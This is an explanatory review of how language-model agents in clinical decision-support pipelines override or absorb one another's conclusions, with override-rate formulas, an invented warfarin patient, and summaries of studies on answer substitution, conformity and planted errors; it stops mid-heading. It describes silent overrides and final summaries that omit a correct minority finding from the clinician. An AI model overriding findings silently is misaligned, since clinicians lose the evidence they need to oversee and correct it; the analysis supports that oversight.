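# Limiting how AI agents override one another in clinical decision support

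## Clinical pipelines of AI agents and what counts as an override

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient when they have to make a decision. In some recent systems, several language-model agents work on the same case in turn, and a later agent can replace an earlier agent's conclusion. The replacement may correct a mistake or discard a sound finding, and the clinician may see only the replacement. Designers therefore have to decide how much power one agent should have over another's conclusions, and what should be recorded when it uses that power.

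Clinical decision support is older and much broader than pipelines of AI agents. *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, gives examples that include computer alerts, order sets, documentation templates and diagnostic support. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from FDA, the US device regulator, notes that people use the term "clinical decision support" in different ways. US law exempts such software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software should let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the recommendation. This review is harder when the recommendation rests on a series of intermediate conclusions and a later step has rewritten some of them.

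Early decision-support programs applied if-then rules written by experts. Later machine-learning systems usually produced a prediction or a risk score in a single step. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, whose output other parts of the system use. In the opinion piece *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) write that agents can also plan a sequence of steps, carry out some of them with tools, check the results and keep information from one step to the next. An agent asked to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (treatment with drugs that slow blood clotting) could look up guidelines, estimate the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and propose a monitoring schedule.

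### Why developers divide a case

A single agent could in principle do all of this, but *Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that single models remain inadequate for complex clinical decisions and that a group of specialised agents comes closer to the way hospital teams work. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025) adds, more concretely, that a single agent may not examine every warning sign of a secondary headache in enough depth. These headaches result from another condition, such as a bleed or an infection, and their warning signs belong to quite different areas of medicine. On 90 cases selected by headache specialists, the paper's multi-agent system, with prompts drawn from clinical guidelines, achieved higher F1 scores (a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms)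 than a single model, and the gain was larger for smaller models.

The "specialists" in that experiment were the same general models under different prompts. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) describes Symptio, a prototype that takes a patient's history before a consultation. Its two agents also share a single fine-tuned model. Their roles are separated more for control than for expertise, because the agent that talks to the patient is instructed to collect information and draw no diagnostic conclusion. Agents that share a model may well share its blind spots, so a second agent does not automatically provide an independent opinion.

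Dividing the work among more agents also increases the number of messages they exchange, and every agent that needs the full record adds more computation. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes one remedy, a manager agent that condenses the team's findings and passes on summaries. However, the agents that receive a summary cannot see what it leaves out.

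### Chains, panels and tiers

In a sequential chain, each agent works on the output of the previous one. The earlier agent is upstream, the later one is downstream, and the handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes the other's input. Symptio is a chain of two agents. The first questions the patient and records symptoms, background, red-flag indicators and confidence values in a structured format, and the second turns that record into a draft for the physician. In 100 simulated consultations, 87 of the histories agreed fully with the reference version. The rest contained 58 discrepancies in individual fields, 28 of them of medium severity and none of high severity.

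AI agents can run in a different order from the one clinicians follow. In the four-agent emergency-department system described in *Development of a Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System* (2024), a physician agent starts with a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A triage nurse agent later uses the physician and pharmacist agents' output to decide how urgent the case is, whereas in a hospital the nurse would usually triage first. According to a scoping review, *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, a system of this kind was more accurate than a single agent. Ge and colleagues object to fixed chains because agents that act in a set order have little means of going back when new evidence turns up. In their design, an orchestrator decides which agent runs next and what it is shown, and can return to an earlier stage to look for missing information.

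A panel has several agents working side by side and a synthesis agent that combines their answers. In the headache system of Wu and colleagues, the orchestrator reads the case and picks from seven specialists, one for each red flag. The chosen specialists work in parallel, and each returns a yes or no with an explanation. A separate function then runs any specialist that the orchestrator chose but failed to call, and the orchestrator assembles the results. The specialists rarely have occasion to contradict one another because they answer different questions. In *UCAgents* (2025), a system for medical questions that involve images, critic agents instead test competing answers to a single question. The leader agent's prompt gives it the "final, binding verdict" and lets it choose an option that the others overlooked if it is very confident, so this synthesis agent can overturn the whole panel.

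Tiers add escalation, which means passing a disputed or uncertain case to a more capable agent or to a clinician. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges agents in three tiers, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. A single raised flag or a consensus within the tier triggers escalation. The next tier can accept the case or send it back down with feedback. A final decision agent then receives every opinion and summaries of the discussions, and resolves any conflicts.

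In that design, a later agent can prevail over an earlier one at two points: the refusal and the final synthesis. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system scored 62.0 on a medical triage benchmark, against 57.1 for the best competing method. Such a score measures only the final answer, so it cannot show how often a later tier reversed a correct judgement.

### An illustrative patient

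The following patient and her results are invented. She is 82 and takes warfarin, an anticoagulant, for an irregular heart rhythm. Two days after a fall at home, she arrives at an emergency department with a new headache. Wu and colleagues list older age, a new headache and onset after an injury among their red flags. If the fall caused bleeding inside her skull, the warfarin may also make it slower to stop.

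Four agents handle her case as a chain:

- The triage agent reads the arrival note and writes "urgent, possible bleed, scan the head now".
- The test-interpretation agent reads her blood results and reports that her blood is clotting more slowly than her treatment target allows.
- The diagnosis agent reads the note and both earlier outputs, and proposes a cause for the headache.
- The medication-safety agent checks the warfarin against that diagnosis and recommends whether to continue it.

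An override occurs when a downstream agent replaces an upstream agent's conclusion on the same question. If the diagnosis agent now concludes "tension headache, routine follow-up", it overrides the triage agent's conclusion about how urgently the patient needs attention. The blood result was not an override, because it added a fact without replacing a conclusion. It would also not be an override if the diagnosis agent narrowed "possible bleed" to a bleed in a particular place.

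Some cases are borderline. If the medication-safety agent writes "continue warfarin, no concern about bleeding", it is nominally answering a question about a drug, but it is also contradicting the triage agent. Anyone who counts overrides by comparing only urgency labels would miss this.

An override is declared when the downstream agent states that it is changing an earlier conclusion. For example, the diagnosis agent might write that it has downgraded the case from urgent to routine because the headache is mild and the patient is alert. A clinician can then dispute that decision. In a silent override, the same agent writes only "routine follow-up" and doesn't mention the earlier warning. A summary that omits the triage note has the same effect, even if nothing was deliberately concealed.

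*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes several such failures at the final decision step. In one, an incorrect majority can overwrite a correct minority, and the final output then omits both the minority's diagnosis and the clinical evidence for it. In another, the deciding agent checks only whether the diagnostic labels match and overlooks serious conflicts in the claims behind them. For example, two agents might both write "headache after a fall" for the invented patient while one assumes that she takes warfarin and the other that she does not, and comparing their labels would not reveal the conflict.

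### Four outcomes and two rates

Whether an override helps depends on the conclusion it replaces. When a later agent reviews the triage agent's judgement of urgency, there are four basic outcomes.

| Triage conclusion | Later agent keeps it | Later agent changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right: "urgent", and she has a bleed | Right and kept: the warning reaches the clinician | Right and overturned: a harmful override |
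| Wrong: "routine", and she has a bleed | Wrong and kept: the error passes through | Wrong and corrected: a corrective override |

Two rates summarise these outcomes over many cases. The harmful override rate, h, is the share of right upstream conclusions that the later agent overturns. The corrective override rate, c, is the share of wrong upstream conclusions that it corrects. The separate denominators matter because right and wrong conclusions are rarely equally common. Where a question has more than two possible answers, an agent can also replace one wrong answer with another, which is an override but counts towards neither rate.

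Let a be the share of upstream conclusions that are right. After review the share is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

so review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ah. Take 1,000 cases in which the triage agent is right 900 times, and a later agent with h at 5% and c at 30%. It overturns 45 right conclusions and corrects 30 wrong ones, which leaves 885 right. The reviewer corrects errors at six times the rate at which it creates them, and the system still gets worse. If the triage agent had been right only 600 times, the same reviewer would have lost 30 and gained 120, for a total of 690. The better the upstream agent, the more selective its reviewer has to be.

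Accuracy alone doesn't show how many findings a reviewer corrected or wrongly overturned. In the first example, a reviewer that changed nothing would finish with 900 right conclusions, and so would one with h at 5% and c at 45%, although the second would have overturned 45 sound findings. The formula also treats all errors as equal, but a missed bleed is worse than an unnecessary scan. To judge whether overrides are safe, a developer would need both rates, ideally with separate figures for changes that raise urgency and changes that lower it.

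### Why a ban on overrides is not enough

The simplest way to reduce h to zero is to forbid overrides, but this also reduces c to zero, so accuracy on the reviewed question stays at the upstream agent's level. If the triage agent had overlooked the warfarin and written "minor fall, no blood thinners, routine", the diagnosis agent could see the drug in the medication list but would be unable to change the urgency.

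A ban also does not stop earlier agents from influencing later ones. The diagnosis agent, working alone, might have spotted the warfarin and suspected a bleed. With the triage note in its input, it may instead repeat "no blood thinners" and settle on a tension headache. It has not replaced any upstream conclusion, but it no longer gives the sound judgement it might have reached. This is an example of answer substitution, where a downstream agent adopts an upstream agent's wrong answer when it would have answered correctly alone. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* that, in tasks outside medicine, wrong messages changed up to 32% of answers that the receiving model would otherwise have got right. They use "override" for the upstream message's effect on the later agent, the opposite direction from the sense defined above.

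Developers of medical AI have begun to test whether errors carry over from one agent to the next. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) uses 30 complex cases, each with a planted upstream error that would flow into treatment decisions unless the system caught it. The full multi-agent system outscored a general-purpose model by 4.07 points and the treatment agent alone by 7.67, which means the treatment agent alone scored 3.60 points below the general-purpose model. The developers attribute the larger gap to the treatment agent's reliance on structured diagnostic information from upstream. An agent that relies so heavily on upstream input can perform much worse when that input is wrong.

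### Autonomy limits

An autonomy limit restricts what an agent may decide, change or do without another agent's or a person's agreement. The familiar limits in medicine apply between software and clinicians. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels. At L0 a system explains medical concepts and gives no personal advice. At L1 it extracts and organises information, such as a medication list from a discharge note. At L2 it makes recommendations about an individual patient but cannot call tools or alter the record. At L3 agents plan and use tools to prepare actions for a clinician to approve.

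Agents can draft orders from L3 upward, but they cannot place them at any of the four levels. For the invented patient, an L2 medication-safety agent could write "consider withholding warfarin until the scan is read", and a clinician who agreed would have to enter the order by hand. Ye and colleagues note that this adds work and a risk of transcription errors. An L3 agent could prepare the order in the record and queue it for signature, but the clinician would have to review it independently before it was carried out. Ye and colleagues foresee later systems that carry out low-risk steps under advance approval, though stopping an anticoagulant seems unlikely to qualify. Dinc and Ardic also separate recommendation from execution, and would keep final decisions with people.

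These levels govern what leaves the system, not what one agent may do to another's conclusion inside it. A pipeline at L2 cannot order anything, but its diagnosis agent could still change "urgent" to "routine" before a clinician opens the file. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, observe that the unit of evaluation may now be an orchestrated sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions, and they call for bounded permissions in such systems. Such permissions might let the diagnosis agent add a competing explanation but not lower the urgency, or let the medication-safety agent block a plan but not write a new one.

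## How one wrong message displaces a correct judgement

Researchers cannot detect answer substitution from an ordinary pipeline run, because they do not know what the downstream agent would have concluded without the upstream message. Gong and colleagues therefore ran the same downstream models several times on the same questions and evidence, changing only the message.

### Hiding, showing and reversing the message

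Their experiment reproduces a single handoff. An upstream agent drafts an answer with its reasoning, and a downstream agent, the receiver, reviews the draft and gives the final answer. In the hidden condition, a neutral placeholder such as "N/A" replaces the draft, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. In the reversed condition, another model rewrites the draft to reach the opposite conclusion but keeps its format and much of its evidence. For the invented patient, the diagnosis agent would read the same medication list, which includes warfarin, three times: once without a triage note, once with a note that wrongly says "no blood thinners", and once with a corrected note.

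None of the tasks was medical. The BIRD benchmark requires models to write database queries. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue contain questions whose answers depend on facts from several passages, and DROP tests reading comprehension. Five receivers answered all 750 questions, which gives 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark. In the main runs, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the drafts, and between 13% and 61% of them were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

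The central measure is message value:

message value = accuracy with the message shown − accuracy with the message hidden

Gong and colleagues measured how much a message changed the receiver's score, with and without the evidence in the prompt. On HotpotQA, gpt-4o-mini as receiver scored 33.1% with neither evidence nor message and 67.4% with the message alone, a message value of +34.3 points. With the evidence, it scored 72.9% when the message was hidden and 67.2% when it was shown, a message value of −5.7 points. Evidence made the message less valuable in all 25 combinations, as expected, because a receiver that already has the facts has less to learn. The negative value is worrying because a receiver that could disregard a bad draft would never do worse after seeing one.

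### What the receivers lost and gained

Gong and colleagues counted a question as independently solvable if the receiver answered it correctly in at least two of three runs with the evidence and no message. The receivers met this standard in 2,667 cases across the 25 combinations. With the message shown, they got 297 of these cases wrong, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% to 32%, with the highest rate for the model kimi-k2.6 on BIRD.

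The BIRD results, with evidence available, show how losses and gains combine:

| Receiver | Right alone | Lost with the message | Wrong alone | Corrected with the message | Message value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 58 | 12 | 92 | 14 | +1.3 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 70 | 18 | 80 | 12 | −4.0 |
| qwen3.6-plus | 96 | 16 | 54 | 9 | −4.7 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 75 | 24 | 75 | 6 | −12.0 |
| glm-5 | 87 | 23 | 63 | 4 | −12.7 |

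For gpt-4o-mini, the message value was close to zero even though 26 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The same thing happened across the whole study, where the weighted average message value with evidence was −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3).

The better a receiver was on its own, the less it tended to gain from messages. The three receivers that solved the most questions alone had negative message values on every benchmark except DROP, while gpt-4o-mini gained 21.8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. The quality of the upstream agent matters too. When Gong and colleagues replaced that agent with other models, including gpt-5.4, the average message value with evidence was never negative in the combinations they tried. Better upstream models made fewer errors, but receivers still got some questions wrong that they could have answered correctly alone.

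The 11.1% figure understates the danger of a wrong message, because many of the 2,667 results involved a correct draft. In a separate HotpotQA test, Gong and colleagues used only questions that the receiver had answered correctly on its own and for which the draft was wrong. After seeing the draft, gpt-4o-mini answered 17 of these 64 questions (26.6%) incorrectly.

Gong and colleagues audited 82 losses to see whether the receiver was copying the draft or was merely confused by the extra text. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver gave the specific wrong answer in the message. They estimate that only about 20% would match by chance, even if every question had just five plausible wrong answers. The audit covered four receivers on HotpotQA and one on MuSiQue, but not BIRD, where the losses were heaviest.

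On HotpotQA questions with a correct draft, corrupting the message lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 57.0%, far below the 90.8% the receiver achieved with no message. Where the draft was wrong, correcting it raised accuracy from 37.0% to 66.7%. Both effects had the same direction in all 11 combinations tested.

A full rewrite changes the supporting reasoning as well as the conclusion, so the researchers also tried a much smaller edit on drafts that were correct, replacing only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. This had a significant effect in four of nine combinations. On MuSiQue, gpt-4o-mini lost 12 of 48 answers, but on BIRD the three receivers together lost only 1 of 113. Changing the conclusion alone can therefore be enough to change a receiver's answer, though apparently not when the receiver is writing a database query from a full description of the database.

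A draft with a wrong conclusion can still contain useful information. Wrong drafts that kimi-k2.6 wrote for MuSiQue lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on questions it could not. In most of the cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared in kimi-k2.6's reasoning, so deleting every doubtful message would also remove some right answers.

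### Ruling out other explanations

A receiver might follow the draft because the prompt describes it as a teammate's work. To test this, Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong drafts as the output of an "unverified tool", or with no source. On the 64 HotpotQA questions, gpt-4o-mini lost 17 answers with the teammate label, 16 with the tool label and 18 with no label. It lost 1 when it received no message. The two other receivers showed no significant difference between labels either, although one lost so few answers that a difference would have been hard to detect. The MuSiQue samples were too small to show whether the label mattered. Deference to a "teammate" is therefore an unlikely explanation on HotpotQA, but the test did not include labels such as "consultant" or "expert".

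In the delayed condition, the receiver answered from the evidence before it saw the message, yet it still abandoned correct answers on all four question-answering benchmarks. The message's influence therefore does not come only from being read first. An obvious safeguard for a clinical pipeline is to ask an agent for an independent opinion before it reads the upstream note. On this evidence, that opinion needs to be stored separately, because the agent may give it up as soon as it reads the note.

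A second try alone does not account for how much more often models were wrong after seeing a message. The researchers gave both groups the same number of attempts, but only one group saw a message. On BIRD, gpt-4o-mini turned 17 right answers into wrong ones with the message and 2 without it, while deepseek-v3.2 did so 9 times with it and never without it. A larger HotpotQA test used the same two-step review in both groups. Among questions with a wrong draft, gpt-4o-mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and 5 correctly only with it.

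As a last control, Gong and colleagues checked the scoring. An automatic scorer can reject a correct "yes" because the receiver added other words, and a message might encourage such wording. When they extracted the yes or no and scored again, the loss rate fell, but not to zero. Some of the apparent harm on the affected benchmarks therefore came from formatting.

### Why instructions and reasoning did not reliably help

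Telling the receiving model, gpt-4o-mini, that the evidence took precedence over the draft made almost no difference, and it still lost 16 of the 64 HotpotQA answers. In another test, a general warning that the message might contain errors helped a little. Pointing to the exact error helped most, but a system that can do this has already found the mistake. Removing wrong drafts also recovered some answers, but removing correct ones lowered accuracy. A filter therefore improves accuracy overall only if its precision is above a break-even point, which was about 66% on one benchmark and about 94% on another.

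Step-by-step reasoning was no more dependable. On HotpotQA, it changed the loss rate by no more than two percentage points in three of four models, and gpt-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%, though none of these changes was statistically significant. On MuSiQue, kimi-k2.6 improved from 14 losses in 15 eligible questions to 10 in 18. Step-by-step reasoning worked far better against conflicts that the researchers had planted, where deepseek-v3.2's loss rate on HotpotQA fell from 45% to 9%. Tests with planted errors may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is against the mistakes upstream agents make naturally. Developers of medical systems also use planted-error cases, which carry the same risk.

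Two annotators read the written reasoning in 60 cases from deepseek-v3.2 and kimi-k2.6 and found that in nearly all of them the receiver had cited relevant evidence before adopting the wrong answer. One question asked which of two film directors was from the United States. According to the evidence, the first was born in Hong Kong and the second in Connecticut. Deepseek wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" the first, and then chose him too "for consistency". In another case the evidence contained two dates for a football victory, and the receiver quoted only the earlier one, which matched the draft.

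A model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of how it reached its answer, so these passages do not reveal the cause. Gong and colleagues leave open whether the receiver discards its own judgement or considers both and gives the message too much weight. In either case, a diagnosis agent could mention the patient's warfarin and still repeat the triage agent's mistaken conclusion, and a check that looked only for a mention of the drug would miss the error.

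There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to clinical systems. The receivers had ideal evidence, such as the exact passages that contained the answer, whereas a hospital record may be incomplete or contradictory. The main experiment used two agents, one handoff and questions whose answers a program could mark. Most of the models were small or have since been superseded. Poorer evidence might make a receiver rely more on other agents, but it would also leave fewer questions that the receiver could have solved alone, so the clinical percentages could be higher or lower.

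### Wrong cues in simulated consultations

A smaller experiment comes closer to clinical work. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used medical exam cases from MedQA to simulate consultations, with GPT-4.1 playing every role. A doctor agent talked to a patient agent for ten turns, could request test results, and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more turns. The doctor agent recorded its best diagnosis after each turn.

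The researchers looked for "fault points", the turns at which that diagnosis changed most. They converted each diagnosis into a numerical representation of its meaning and compared it with the previous turn's. A turn counted as a fault point if the similarity was in the lowest tenth of all turns across 214 cases. At that point, another agent inserted a suggestion to simulate a human intervention. The suggestion named a specialty and a narrower category, such as dermatology and skin cysts. It was either right or wrong, and came with or without reasons.

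The doctor agent's baseline accuracy across 50 cases was 50%. Correct cues raised it to 56%, or to 60% when they came with reasons. Wrong cues lowered it to 48%, with or without reasons. This is a net loss of one case in 50, compared with a gain of up to five cases from correct cues. The doctor agent sometimes resisted wrong cues. In one consultation, it took up a false suggestion of viral encephalitis, a brain infection, but then returned to the patient's long use of the antipsychotic haloperidol and favoured a diagnosis of a dangerous reaction to the drug.

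Accuracy fell far more in a subset of 25 cases that had fault points in both the patient and the specialist phase. Wrong cues lowered it from a baseline of 60% (15 correct diagnoses) to between 32% and 48% (8 to 12), depending on the phase and on whether the cue included reasons. With correct cues, accuracy ranged from 52% to 76%, so one version of the correct cue coincided with a score below the baseline. With so few cases, a difference of three or four diagnoses can change the apparent conclusion.

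According to the paper's abstract, incorrect or biased interventions reduced performance by "up to 6%". That figure fits only a separate 50-case test of cues that imitated cognitive biases, in which an overconfident cue lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. In the 25-case results, the largest fall was 28 percentage points. The table for the test of repeated cues also gives a baseline of 19.0% for 25 cases, which is impossible because each case is worth four percentage points. The same baseline appears in a different test with 21 cases, where it is possible. The effect of repeated wrong cues relative to no cue is therefore unclear.

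Liu and colleagues also scored the doctor agent's three and five most likely diagnoses. In the main 50-case comparison, these scores were above the baseline with all four kinds of cue, including the wrong ones. A wrong cue could evidently push the right diagnosis out of first place but leave it on the list. A clinician who saw the whole list would be more likely to notice the right diagnosis than one who saw only one recommendation.

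This study supports the idea that a misleading message can affect a medical conversation between agents. It reports overall accuracy, whereas Gong and colleagues measure answer substitution, the share of individually correct diagnoses that a cue displaced. The wrong cue in this study also named a category rather than a final diagnosis, and it came from an agent that knew the right answer.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

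When an agent sees several answers instead of one draft, it may follow the majority, which researchers call conformity. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* whether conformity repairs errors as readily as it creates them. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again.

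In the comparison condition, where three peers gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their initially correct answers. They abandoned 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Agreement on the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of initial errors that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models also changed 56.8% of their initial errors to that answer, so several agents that began with different mistakes could end up making the same one.

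The asymmetry has several possible explanations. The peers gave answers without reasons, and a bare answer may be enough to unsettle a correct judgement but not to help a model with a question it could not solve. As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, the questions that the models first got wrong were also probably harder. The mixed condition already favours the right answer, which has more votes than any alternative, so unanimous support for it adds less than unanimous opposition takes away. The models also differed greatly. When the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4%.

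Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found a more favourable balance with five GPT-4o agents. On questions where the agents had disagreed, 37% of answers changed when an agent reconsidered without seeing any other answers. Of the answers that did not change in that condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw what its peers had chosen. These 960 switches comprised 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another.

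When at least one peer had the right answer, corrections were more common than harmful changes by 8.75 percentage points, after adjustment for how many peers agreed with the agent's first answer. However, about half of the agents that were wrong and had not changed their answer on reconsideration had no correct peer. The two studies used different models, and the peers' answers arose in different ways, so the results do not establish a general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct. In both studies, it mattered whether a right answer was available. In a simple chain, the upstream agent may be the only peer, and if it is wrong, the downstream agent receives no correct alternative.

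A wrong answer is more persuasive when it comes with an explanation. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on cases chosen because it seemed susceptible, and found that it adopted a bare wrong answer 64.4% of the time and one with a plausible false explanation 87.0% of the time. Two other models adopted bare wrong answers much less often but showed the same increase when explanations were added. The explanations were longer than the bare answers, so length may have contributed.

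How much the source of a message matters depends on how it is labelled. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) repeated a wrong answer to six open models without attributing it to anyone, and the models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked again. This agrees with the label control of Gong and colleagues, but Hu and Qu also found that attributing the answer to an expert panel increased the effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) identifies the credibility label, such as "experts" rather than "friends", as the dominant influence in its experiments. Clinical pipelines often name their agents "physician" or "specialist", and these titles could make a message more influential even when the same model plays every role.

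The way a disagreement is presented to a model may also matter. Kim and Khashabi (2025) report in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models often gave way when a user disputed their answer in a follow-up turn, but frequently picked the right response when they judged the same two responses side by side. A pipeline could similarly show an agent two conclusions to compare, without saying which agent reached each one. The experiment tested challenges from users, so it does not show whether this would protect a clinical agent from another agent's error.

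In experiments by Qu and colleagues, general instructions to think harder reduced both harmful and helpful changes of answer. A final request to reconsider reduced the loss of correct answers from 63.9% to 41.2% when all peers were wrong, but it also reduced the correction of wrong answers from 52.7% to 33.4% when all peers were right. Hao and colleagues had a similar result when they encouraged independence in the agents most likely to follow others. Both kinds of change became rarer, with no detectable gain in accuracy. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu explains why it is difficult to build a safeguard that blocks only harmful changes. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the safeguard must be able to determine whether it was.

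## How errors build up across a clinical pipeline

Suppose a clinical pipeline has five steps, each right for 95% of patients, and later agents never repair earlier mistakes. If errors at different steps are independent, all five steps are right for 0.95⁵ of patients, or about 77%. A developer who tested each agent separately would see five scores of 95% and could easily miss that almost one patient in four has an error somewhere in the pipeline.

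The chain's accuracy also depends on how the errors overlap. It is right for 95% of patients if all five agents fail on the same patients, but for only 75% if each agent fails on different ones. Agents that share a model also share some blind spots, so their accuracy as a chain is probably closer to 95%.

### What repeated review does to accuracy

The calculation changes once later agents can override earlier ones. If a share p of conclusions is right before a review, the harmful and corrective override rates, h and c, give the share that is right afterwards:

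p' = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c

Take a first agent that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer with h at 5% and c at 20%. The reviewer keeps 85.5 of the 90 percentage points and gains 2 from corrections, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. A second reviewer with the same rates lowers it to 85.6%. If the first agent had been right only 60% of the time, the same reviewers would have helped:

| Reviews | First agent right 90% of the time | First agent right 60% of the time |
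|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 78.9% |

Both columns approach 80%. At that level, the right conclusions lost in each review equal the wrong ones corrected, so ph = (1 − p)c, which gives

p = c/(c + h) = 0.20/0.25 = 80%

Each review multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − h − c, which here is 0.75. After enough reviews, accuracy depends almost entirely on the reviewers. Improving the first agent from 90% to 95% would raise accuracy after three reviews by only about two points. To hold accuracy at 90%, the reviewers would have to correct errors at nine times the rate at which they create them. The five-step chain is the special case in which c is zero. The first agent starts at 95%, and each of the next four loses 5% of the remaining correct answers.

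The formula assumes that h and c are the same at every review. But the first reviewer is likely to correct the easy errors and leave the hard ones, which lowers c for the second reviewer. It may also overturn the weakest correct conclusions, which lowers h. If the second reviewer runs on the same model and endorses what the first one left, accuracy stays at 87.5%. Accuracy could also drop below 80% if answer substitution makes a wrong conclusion harder to correct each time another agent repeats it, because c would fall while h would not.

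The formula also treats every conclusion as simply right or wrong, although a diagnosis can be partly right.

### Easy and hard medical questions

The formula predicts that extra agents help most where the first answer is often wrong. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* on 862 questions, chosen because fewer than half of the models they tried could answer them. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 27.8% alone and 35.1% inside MDAgents, a system that recruits groups of specialist agents for harder questions. However, o3-mini reached 32.7% when prompted to reason step by step, so a large part of the gain did not require several agents.

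When initial accuracy is low, even a careless reviewer can improve it. A reviewer that overturned 20% of right answers and corrected 18% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 27.8% to about 35%, but would lower it from 90% to about 74%.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* covers a wider range of questions. It compares six multi-agent systems with the same models working alone, using four models and six medical datasets, with 100 questions per dataset. The multi-agent system scored higher in 57 of the 144 resulting pairs of scores, lower in 70 and the same in 17. Where the single model scored at least 90%, adding agents raised the score in 6 of 30 pairs and lowered it in 20. Where the single model scored below 70%, adding agents raised the score in 27 of 42 pairs and lowered it in 10.

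This pattern fits the formula but does not strongly confirm it. A difference of one or two points means little on 100 questions, and a model that scored unusually well by luck would tend to score worse on a second attempt. The systems also do much more than review a finished answer.

### Models in which different errors spread differently

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of error propagation that distinguishes factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. The distinction is useful because an agent may catch a wrong date but pass on an invented symptom, which a single pair of rates cannot describe.

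They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another language model then scored how far the two runs differed at each agent's input and output, separately for each error type. From these scores, Yu and colleagues estimated two matrices for each agent. The matrix A describes how changes in the original material and in upstream messages alter the agent's input. The matrix M describes how a change in the input alters the output:

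change in input = A × (changes in source and upstream messages)

change in output = M × (change in input)

Multiplying the matrices along the workflow predicts how much an inserted error will change the final output.

In an invented example with two error types, a factual error of size 0.5 enters the first agent, which passes on 60% of it and also turns 20% of it into unsupported claims. Its output has a factual error of 0.3 and unsupported claims of 0.1. The second agent checks facts well and passes on only 20% of the factual error, but it passes on 90% of the unsupported claims. The final output has a factual error of 0.06 and unsupported claims of 0.09. The pipeline has reduced the original error, but most of the remaining error is unsupported claims, which a final check for factual errors alone would miss.

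Yu and colleagues tested the model on six workflows, including chains, votes and debates, with three Qwen models. Its predictions ranked the test conditions by how strongly they responded to inserted errors. This ranking correlated with the measured one at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. They also used the measurements to find the agent whose work had deteriorated more than its upstream input could explain. Giving that agent retrieved evidence improved accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

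The sizes in this model are amounts of changed content, not probabilities of a wrong answer, so they cannot replace h and c in the formula above. The model is also linear, so doubling the change in the input always doubles the predicted change in the output. It would not fit an agent that ignores a weak false hint but follows a strong one. The test questions covered general knowledge and subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, and none was a clinical case.

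Errors do not always grow along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains across ten subject areas, with each agent seeing the question and all earlier answers. To score each answer, they compared each claim in it with reference facts and combined the result with a language model's judgement. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

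One possible explanation is that later agents removed some true claims along with unsupported ones. In a clinical summary, the lost claim might be that the patient takes warfarin. Accuracy fell by only two points and the tasks were not clinical, so the experiment is mainly evidence against the assumption that adding agents necessarily leads to more made-up claims.

### The best components in a poor pipeline

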